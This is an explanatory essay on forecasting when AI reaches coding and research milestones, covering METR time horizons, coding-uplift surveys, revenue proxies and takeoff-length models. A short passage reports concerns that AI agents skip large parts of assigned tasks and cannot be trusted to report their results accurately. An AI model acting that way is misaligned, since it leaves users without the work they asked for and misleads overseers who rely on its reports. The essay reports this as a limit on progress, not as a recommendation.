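The automated coder milestone is parity in coding. A reader of Greenblatt's post thought it should come later than parity in AI research, and asked why he gave it a higher probability for every year. Parity in research is usually harder because the AIs have to make up for losing the scientists as well as the coders. The definitions don't guarantee that parity in coding comes first, since AIs with brilliant research taste could reach parity in research while still coding worse than the human staff. But this order is likely if AI masters coding before the other skills research needs.

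Any AI that meets the November 2026 wording of the superhuman AI researcher milestone has also reached research parity at a company, because it has to beat the world's best researchers and not just that company's own staff.

It may still fail Cotra's 25% test. The toy example can be applied to research by assuming that the world's best researchers would get 6.25 times as much done as the company's own staff, the figure that Kokotajlo and Lifland's friends gave for replacing median researchers with the best. AIs that produced 6.25 units alone would match the best researchers. But with the company's own staff working on the weak tasks, the total would be about 36 units, so firing them would reduce the company's research by more than 80%.

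## How do forecasters tell how far off a coding milestone is?

No test shows directly whether an AI is an automated coder or a superhuman coder. Forecasters instead track a proxy, which is something they can measure or estimate that rises as AI gets better at coding. They guess how high the proxy will be when AI reaches the milestone and extend its trend to that level. If the proxy doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

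$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{level at the milestone}}{\text{level today}}\right).$$

At first the AI Futures Project used only METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. In August 2026 it added two more proxies, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company, because it had lost confidence that anyone could say what time horizon an automated coder would have.

### How METR computes a time horizon

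METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks from research and software engineering. METR had skilled people work on the tasks to estimate how long each one takes a human. They knew the field but had never seen the particular task or its code, so a company's own engineers, who know their systems well, might need much less time for the same job.

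METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to each AI's results. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $h$ is the AI's 50% time horizon and $k$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter. It is a quarter of $h$ if $k$ is 1, and a tenth of $h$ if $k$ is 0.6, so an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours might have an 80% horizon of three hours or of little more than one.

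The curve is least certain for the longest tasks, which are the ones that matter for forecasts. METR's January 2026 update enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Soon afterwards, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally because the suite had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long those would take people, and Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the suite.

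The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at Kokotajlo's April 2026 estimate of one doubling every four months. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans add a smaller uncertainty. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for them might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of zero to 60%. Even a 60% cut would set the trend back by about five months.

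### What time horizon would an automated coder have?

In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed this to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". At a four-month doubling time, the cut removes 1.6 doublings and brings the milestone forward by about six months. His median for the automated coder moved by about a year and a half in that update, so a substantial part of the change came from his new opinion about the threshold. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which accounts for some of the rest.

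Much lower and much higher thresholds are also defensible. One month might be enough, because engineers already divide their work into pieces that take a month or less, and an AI that could do each piece could leave notes for the next one. The right threshold might instead be 100 years, because a leading company's code is the work of hundreds of people over several years, and an AI that replaces them all has to keep all of it working.

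The second threshold is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the two forecasters would give dates nearly three and a half years apart even if they agreed on every measurement. Lifland and colleagues doubted in August 2026 that any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone. An AI might handle arbitrarily long tasks of the kinds in METR's suite and still be unable to do some other part of a company's coding.

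### Does the trend get steeper?

Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last. Here is how long ten doublings take if the first takes four months:

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Takes 10% longer | 64 months |
| Takes the same time | 40 months |
| Takes 10% less time | 26 months |
| Takes 20% less time | 18 months |

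In the last two rows, growth is faster than exponential, or "superexponential". Greenblatt's argument for this is that an AI that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep working for as long as a task lasts. It may need new skills to go from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, but almost none to go from one year to two. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The threshold then matters less, because after the first ten doublings the next ten take only nine months.

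The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how much more or less effective compute each successive doubling of time horizon requires. In METR's research note on his simpler model, Kwa wrote that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, which is one reason he left time horizon out of the simpler model.

Past data may not show how steep the trend will get, because equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AIs that improved steadily would have passed through the easy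 stretch quickly, and someone looking only at the time horizon might think that progress had sped up and then slowed down. Above 30 minutes the relationship is close to a straight line, which is somewhat reassuring about recent doublings, but these results don't show whether the line continues to tasks that take people a year.

### Huge tasks that are easy to check

In early 2026, Greenblatt found that AI could do some software tasks far longer than METR's estimates suggest. He gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. With an hour or two of written guidance from him and an occasional reminder, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the resulting programs matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

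These tasks were unusually easy to check. An AI can write a set of tests for such a program, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat. Bad decisions do little lasting harm because the tests keep exposing them. Easy checking also helps AI companies train models for this kind of work.

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, whereas he had expected about 4 times. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's suite. If a model's horizon on METR's suite is 12 hours, it might be six working weeks on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on a company's ordinary work. If horizons double every four months, going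 from the shorter horizon to the longer one would take nearly two years.

An AI with a horizon of years on such tasks can still be a long way from an automated coder. One reason is reliability. Greenblatt expected horizons at 90% reliability to be hours or days even where the 50% horizon was years. The other reason is that an automated coder has to cover all of a company's coding, and most AI research is unlike these tasks. For example, checking whether a change to a large training run works may require another expensive run. Greenblatt also had his agents try to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

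Some of a company's work fits the description, such as building well-specified internal tools or writing a fast version of an experiment from exact instructions. Greenblatt expected that AIs that were very good at only these tasks would speed up research moderately, until something else limited progress. He still moved his forecasts earlier, partly because he had seen time horizons grow superexponentially in one real area of work.

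The writer Ramez Naam thinks that horizons from benchmarks are badly misleading about real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. (These benchmark horizons were extrapolations from models' scores on a general index of ability, not METR's direct measurements.)

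If the gap is growing, dates based on time horizon are too early, because progress on the benchmark is faster than progress on the work it stands for. With a constant gap, the forecaster could multiply the threshold by 33 and get the same date. Naam says the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. In March, Greenblatt had seen no rapid growth in the much smaller gap he estimated.

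### Why AI's abilities have become harder to measure

METR updated its time horizon estimates in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

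At that rate, the horizon a year later will be about ten working weeks. To measure it the original way, METR would have to find longer tasks and pay skilled people to spend months on each. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Estimating how long a task takes is cheaper than paying people to do it, but any error in the estimates causes an error in the measured horizon.

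The other difficulty is checking the results. METR's original time horizon plot relied heavily on tasks that a computer can check, and METR has now added more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human experts have to grade work like this, which is slow, and they may disagree.

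With the newest models, METR has had to rely on more than its own tests. In its November 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based that conclusion mainly on one research task, along with Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

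Other tests show the same difference between checkable tasks and ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its general index of ability.

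Weak judgement is a bigger obstacle to replacing researchers than to replacing coders, so these results bear more on the superhuman AI researcher than on the automated coder. But coding takes judgement too. Greenblatt found that AI's poor sense of software design often held it back when he hadn't specified the task in detail.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

Coding uplift measures AI's effect on the work that forecasters care about, so they don't have to convert from benchmark tasks. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate uplift minus 1, which is the extra output that AI provides.

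In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder. (The last number is so high because human engineers can concentrate on whatever AI does worst.) The extra output therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 5 \times 4.2 \approx 21 \text{ months}.$$

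Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Kokotajlo's actual median was earlier, November 2027, because he used the full AI Futures Model, in which uplift minus 1 doubles faster as AI approaches the milestone.

The simple version makes it easy to see which estimates matter. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the others:

| Estimate changed | Doublings needed | Arrival |
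|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 4 | 1.6 | April 2027 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 100 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |

Raising the uplift threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months to the forecast. Moving the time horizon threshold from one month to 100 years added more than 40 months. The AI Futures Project prefers uplift mainly because the choice of threshold affects the forecast less.

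The comparison makes uplift look slightly better than it is, because 20 and 32 are both the authors' own numbers. In the earlier toy example, the uplift at the milestone ranged from about 4 to about 100, depending on the share of tasks AI was weak at. Those two thresholds give dates 25 months apart. This range is still narrower than the one for time horizon, but the uplift at the milestone is less certain than the first comparison suggests.

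Today's uplift affects the forecast date more than the threshold does. Uplifts of 1.04 and 4, the lowest and highest figures in the evidence Kokotajlo cites, give dates 31 months apart.

### How much does AI speed up coding now?

The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found uplifts from 1.04 to 1.2. The figure of 4 is the geometric mean of Anthropic staff's answers to an internal survey in April 2026. The survey's figure implies 15 to 75 times as much extra output as the study's range does.

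METR thinks its own numbers are too low because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. METR's February 2026 progress report also points out that many developers now use several AI agents at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. A developer who supervises three tasks at once for two hours might record two hours for each task, for a total of six.

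The survey probably errs in the other direction. Anthropic's staff had to estimate how much they would have done without AI, and Lifland and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the benefit. But part of the difference could be real, because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had used internally since February but released only in April, after METR had published its results.

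Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. He also had a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI made AI research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive. Coding uplift should be higher, because AI helps more with coding than with the rest of the work. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is reasonable given this evidence, but it is a judgement based on figures that differ widely.

The public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is another source of evidence. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed included more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

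The doubling time depends even more on Anthropic's surveys. An earlier survey, about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, gave a median uplift of 1.25. Going from 1.25 to 4 multiplies the extra output by 12 (from 0.25 to 3). That is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, which would be a doubling time of about two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's models, so Lifland and colleagues calculated as if it had come out when the trend would have predicted. This stretches the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months because Lifland and Greenblatt both had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

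A constant bias in the surveys wouldn't affect the doubling time. If staff always report three times the true extra output, the true uplift rose from 1.08 to 2, and the extra output still grew 12-fold. But if the bias grew between surveys, the true doubling time is longer than the surveys suggest. For example, if the first survey was accurate and the second was three times too high, the extra output grew only 4-fold, and the doubling time is about six months. The wait for an automated coder would then be about 26 months, compared with 15 months at a doubling time of 3.5 months.

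The two surveys also differed in method. The first covered some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and reported a median, while the second reported a geometric mean. A trend based on two such different data points is weak evidence.

Halstead suggested that the trend could slow if AI keeps getting better at the technical side of coding but people still can't trust it to do what they asked or to report its results accurately. Greenblatt ran into this problem when Opus 4.5 repeatedly skipped large parts of the tasks he gave it. Halstead noted that such failures already reduce uplift, so today's trend includes their effect. But if companies fix them more slowly than technical ability improves, they will become the main limit on uplift.

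### Extrapolating revenue

The third method is based on the idea that customers pay more for AI as it gets more capable. Lifland and colleagues relate the leading AI developer's annualised revenue (its latest month's revenue times 12) to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August 2026 the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it reaches the automated coder milestone.

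They expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. At those rates, two forecasters whose revenue thresholds differ by a factor of ten will give dates 14 to 17 months apart.

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it is only loosely connected to coding. It can rise because a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or makes a larger profit on each sale. Customers also buy AI for many purposes besides coding. And a company could keep its best coding model for its own research, where it would earn nothing directly.

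### How much should the agreement reassure anyone?

The AI Futures Model combines the three methods using weights that each of its three authors chose individually. Overall, they gave uplift the most weight, because they have a better idea of its level at the milestone and because uplift minus 1 should grow closer to exponentially than time horizon. But time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, and it relates to coding more directly than revenue does.

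All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. The agreement struck Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied. He had a fourth estimate from comparing real events with the AI 2027 scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the pace were 60%.

The agreement is some evidence that no single proxy has badly misled the forecasters, but the estimates aren't independent. The same people chose the thresholds for all the methods, and a forecaster who already expects 2028 may find a threshold that leads to 2028 more plausible. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased in this way. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his. The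 three methods also share the AI Futures Model's projections of compute and software progress, so an error in those would affect all three.

The forecasters remained very uncertain. Their August forecasts assume that only technical limits slow AI down, yet Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder still ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Halstead's ran to 2050 and Lifland's to 2070. Lifland lengthened his partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

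Within three months, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The finding didn't directly test any of the three proxies, because it concerned the speed of progress rather than the date of the automated coder. But it suggested that the model they shared was wrong about something important, which agreement between the methods could not have revealed.

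## How does the choice of milestones change the length of the takeoff?

After estimating when AI will reach a coding milestone, forecasters estimate how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project's median was about a year. With Lifland's parameters, its December 2025 model gave only a 26% chance of a year or less. The forecasters had changed their minds about how quickly AI would improve itself, and they were also measuring takeoff from an earlier milestone.

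### Human years and multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland's method in April 2025 treats each gap between milestones as a distance, measured in years of human research without AI or extra compute, and the progress multiplier as a speed. These were their medians:

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Calendar years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
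| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

On these numbers, AI does 118 years of human research in about a year.

Within each gap, the multiplier rises exponentially from its starting value to its final one. If a gap takes $H$ human years and the multiplier goes from $m_0$ to $m_1$, the calendar time is

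$$t = H \times \frac{1/m_0 - 1/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}.$$

For the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, this gives

$$4 \times \frac{1/5 - 1/25}{\ln 5} \approx 0.4 \text{ years},$$

or just under five months. The 15% chance that there is no gap at all lowers the median to about four months, which matches the 0.3 years in the table.

The multiplier at the start of a gap affects its length more than the multiplier at the end, because most of the time passes while the multiplier is still low. If the superhuman coder's multiplier were 2 instead of 5, the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher would last nearly nine months. Doubling the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier to 50 would shorten the gap by only one month.

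Lifland explained on AXRP that it makes sense to divide human years by a multiplier because the human years already account for ideas getting harder to find as software improves. This difficulty means that an AI that doubles the speed of research doesn't make software improve twice as fast forever. The imaginary humans start from the same software as the AI and face the same hard problems, so their years include the same slowdown.

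The three calendar medians add up to less than ten months, but the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was 13 months. Each gap could be a few months shorter than its median or many years longer, and a single long gap delays every later milestone. The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals show, because the simulation treated the multipliers as known.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who expected slower takeoffs because they thought AI would speed up research less. Three of them estimated that humans would need 11.5 years to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one, fewer than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. But they expected the step to take a year with AI's help, rather than 0.3 years. That implies an average multiplier of about 12, compared with more than 60 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

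### Could the first superhuman coder already be a superhuman researcher?

Kokotajlo and Lifland had three reasons for giving a 15% chance that the two milestones would arrive together. First, people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. Computers beat people at chess long before robots could walk well, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Second, an AI trained to be an excellent coder might become an excellent researcher without further training, if the two jobs are similar enough. Third, great engineers and great scientists may differ mainly in what they know, and share general skills such as planning and noticing when they are stuck.

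In the other 85% of cases, the wait depends on what the AI lacks:

| What the AI needs | Probability | Human years | Calendar time at multipliers of 5 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 0 | None |
| New training tasks that cost no more compute | 25% | 2 | 2 months |
| New training tasks that cost much more compute | 30% | About 5 | 6 months |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 | 6 months |

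The last two cases have an upper estimate of 15 human years, which would take 18 months.

These probabilities assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that most obstacles to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also prevent a superhuman coder, so a company that had the coder by then would probably have overcome them. The 15% may not apply if the coder arrives in a different year.

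It also wouldn't apply to the automated coder, which arrives no later than the superhuman coder. AI's research taste has had no more time to improve by then, so it is no more likely to already match that of the best researchers.

### Where 19 and 95 years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that by the time AI matched a company's median researcher, people would have done about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace. They guessed that humans would need 5 more years to reach the superhuman AI researcher, which would bring the total to 15 years, or 1.5 times as much.

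The superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far away on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to be multiplied by 1.5 two more times, which brings it to $15 \times 1.5^2$, or about 34. The increase from 15 to 34 is about 19 years of additional research.

The result depends heavily on the guess of 5 years. The same calculation gives 2.3 years instead of 19 if the guess is 1 year, and nearly 400 if the guess is 25. Their 80% interval for the guess ran from 1 to 25 years, which explains why the interval for the gap is so wide.

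For the gap to artificial superintelligence, they estimated that AI would need another 1.5 jumps of the same kind, with a range of 0.3 to 7.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a million years was probably too high for the upper end. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness is that it's hard to know how to ask anyone about human-only years. Nobody has worked for decades on the same chips, so researchers can't answer from experience.

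### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

The AI Futures Model simulates coding, research taste and a growing supply of compute together, instead of using human years. Better coding helps less and less as experiments use up the available compute, but better taste makes every experiment more valuable. An AI with five times the taste makes five times as much progress from the same chips, until taste approaches its upper limit.

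The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore depend mostly on whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of the progress multiplier faster than the one before, once AI has fully automated research. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

Two things change each time the multiplier doubles. Research goes twice as fast, but the easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling needs more research. If it needs 1.4 times as much, it takes 0.7 times as long as the last. If it needs 2.4 times as much, it takes 1.2 times as long. This ratio between one doubling time and the next is called $b$, and in the model it is

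$$b = \frac{2^{\beta/m}}{2}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of times a company has to double its accumulated research to make its software twice as efficient, and $m$ is the number of times taste doubles when software becomes twice as efficient. Lifland's median values were $\beta = 0.315$ and $m = 0.248$, so $b$ was about 1.2. The AI 2027 forecast implied a $b$ of about 0.7.

The difference is large over a whole takeoff. Going from a multiplier of 5 to one of 2,000 is a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, $n$ doublings take

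$$d \times \frac{1-b^n}{1-b}.$$

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the multiplier took about three months to rise from 5 to 10. Here is how long the whole takeoff lasts if it starts at that pace and compute doesn't grow:

| $b$ | Length, in multiples of the first doubling | Length if the first doubling takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 10 months |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 18 months |
| 1.0 | 8.6 | 26 months |
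| 1.2 | 19.2 | 4.8 years |

The 4.8 years in the last row is much too long as a forecast, because companies would keep adding chips. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Kwa assumed, a company would have almost 100 times as much after 4.8 years, but only about twice as much after the ten months in the top row. Ignoring compute growth therefore matters much more for a slow takeoff than for a fast one. This is why the December 2025 model gave less probability than the AI 2027 forecast to very slow takeoffs as well as to very fast ones.

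Lifland was very uncertain about $b$. Doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% $b$ was at least as low as in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change from 0.7 to 1.2 to a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. In the old forecast, the rate followed from Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about the first gap. For the new one, they looked at how quickly AI had gone from weak to strong human performance in other fields. That is better evidence, though research taste may not improve at the same rate as skills in those fields.

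Other forecasters' estimates of $b$ fall on both sides of 1. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's best guess in 2022 corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.7, and his estimate by 2025 to about 0.9. Erdil and Barnett at Epoch AI argued that the need for experiments and data would probably keep $b$ near or above 1, and that if it started lower it would soon rise. In that case, software efficiency would increase less than tenfold before the explosion ended.

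Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that such estimates rely too much on how little compute new software needs to match old AIs, and too little on abilities that the old methods could never have reached. They pointed out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. The example is a good reason to expect a lower $b$ than efficiency data suggest, but it doesn't show how much lower.

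### Start and end points matter differently in fast and slow takeoffs

The value of $b$ also determines which gaps take up most of the time. This table divides the ten-month and 4.8-year takeoffs at the AI 2027 milestones, using the same multipliers and the same three-month first doubling:

| Gap | Months if $b$ is 0.7 | Months if $b$ is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 5.6 | 8 |
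| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 3.0 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 0.9 | 31 |

Starting the measurement at the superhuman AI researcher shortens the fast takeoff by more than half and the slow one by a seventh. Ending it at the superintelligent AI researcher shortens the slow takeoff by about half and the fast one by less than a tenth.

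When $b$ is 0.7, making the final milestone more demanding hardly lengthens the takeoff. If superintelligence required a multiplier of 4,000 instead of 2,000, the takeoff would last four days longer. When $b$ is 1.2, the same change adds more than a year. A precise definition of superintelligence therefore matters much more for people who expect a slow takeoff than for people who expect a fast one.

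### How the odds have changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published these chances for the time from automated coder to artificial superintelligence:

| | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| The model with Lifland's parameters | 26% | 43% |
| Lifland's own view | 30% | 60% |

Lifland raised the odds because the model leaves out ways AI could increase the supply of compute, such as designing better chips and automating the factories that make them. These take longer than software improvements, so they affect the three-year figure more. A company with vast AI labour could also switch to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo had similar views, and he trusted the model less for takeoff than for timelines.

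Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If the takeoff slowed by the same proportion, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, about 18 months instead of 12. They later raised the estimate to 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months. But the takeoff may not slow by the same proportion, because its length depends on how much AI improves itself, while earlier progress depends mostly on people and chips.

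In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates for both the automated coder and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, so the expected time between them hardly changed.

The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Project's model added training runs, which made takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. A better training method helps only after a company has trained an AI system with it, so even if research were instant, progress would have to wait for training runs.

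In the same update, Lifland made a change in the other direction by raising his estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves and how much better the top researchers are than the median. If everything else stays as it was in December, his new numbers lower $b$ from 1.2 to about 1.07. Putting Halstead's and Kokotajlo's estimates into the same formula gives about 0.9 for each. This calculation is rough because the three may differ on other inputs too, but it suggests that fairly small differences of opinion about taste are enough to decide whether doublings get faster or slower.

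Halstead also adjusted the model's results by hand. Because AI would probably speed up chip production, he gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length, picked at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In a quarter of the simulations he set a minimum of six months, to allow for delays that the model might leave out.

In November 2026, after METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

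### Starting from the automated coder makes the same takeoff longer

A takeoff measured from the automated coder includes the time between the automated coder and the superhuman coder, which is roughly a year in the AI Futures Model with Lifland's median parameters. If superintelligence arrives a year after the superhuman coder, the takeoff lasts about two years when measured from the automated coder, instead of one year when measured from the superhuman coder.

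In the December 2025 results, the model with Lifland's parameters gave a 38% chance that going from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take no longer than AI 2027's median of about a year. Measured from the automated coder instead, the chance of a takeoff within a year was 26%. Both figures come from the same simulations, so the difference is almost entirely due to the starting milestone. Someone who compared the 26% with AI 2027's forecast would think the forecasters had become more sceptical of fast takeoffs than they had.

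The final milestone has also changed. In August, Lifland and colleagues described takeoff mainly as the time from automated coder to TED-AI. TED-AI is a weaker milestone than artificial superintelligence, so a takeoff that ends there looks shorter than the December one even if nothing else has changed.

Forecasters can give similar probabilities for the length of takeoff while measuring it between different milestones. Davidson gives a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 50% chance that it lasts less than three, close to Lifland's 30% and 60%. But Davidson starts measuring when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, which his report for Open Philanthropy weights by their economic value in 2020. Lifland starts when AI automates coding, which may come later, and stops at a much higher level of ability. Their similar percentages are therefore weak evidence that they expect the same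 events.

Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean when they give an AI timeline, including a given capability, an effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. To compare two forecasts, a reader needs each forecaster's dates for the same pair of milestones. If one forecaster has never dated a milestone, the reader can't work out the missing date with a general conversion factor, because the forecasters also disagree about the time between milestones.

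### How much does a coding milestone tell you about what follows?

A coding milestone is a good sign of a fast takeoff only if AI's research taste is close behind its coding ability and a compute shortage doesn't cancel most of the benefit. The table below shows how long AI would take to go from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher under different assumptions about both. The multiplier at the superhuman coder milestone is lower if compute is scarcer, but in every case it reaches 25 by the superhuman AI researcher milestone.

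| Human years of research still needed | Time if the coder's multiplier is 5 | Time if the coder's multiplier is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 2 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 15 | 18 months | 33 months |

The wait after the same coding milestone could therefore be zero or nearly three years. It would be longer if compute also limited the superhuman AI researcher to a multiplier below 25.

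There is some evidence that AI's research taste isn't far behind its coding ability. In August 2026, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. By all three authors' estimates, AI had not yet automated coding at that point. If the result holds for research in general, AI could have good taste by the time it can do all the coding, and the gap between the milestones would be short. But taste on checkable tasks may not carry over to setting a company's research direction for the next year.

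The AI Futures Model also links early coding automation to fast takeoffs. In simulations where the superhuman coder arrived in 2027, $b$ was below AI 2027's value 35% of the time, twice the share in all simulations. This is partly because the forecasters assumed that AIs that improve quickly at coding also improve quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the model was right to link early automation to fast takeoffs. If coding automation comes late, companies will have built up huge amounts of compute by then, which he thought could make the takeoff extremely fast.

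This argument suggests that a company short of compute may take longer to automate coding, but that the chips it adds in the meantime will help the AI improve faster afterwards. A late date for the automated coder is therefore weak evidence for a slow takeoff.

Models that leave out research taste can exclude the fastest takeoffs. In METR's research note, Kwa acknowledges that takeoff could be faster than his simple model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

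Even excellent research taste may not lead quickly to TED-AI if data from other fields is scarce. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that people who expect such a shortage can accept that AI will soon automate AI research and still expect a long wait for TED-AI. He finds this obstacle plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position. If it exists, a coding milestone could be a good guide to when AI will automate AI research but not to when it will match experts in medicine or law.

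## Did AI research speed up before the milestones predicted it would?

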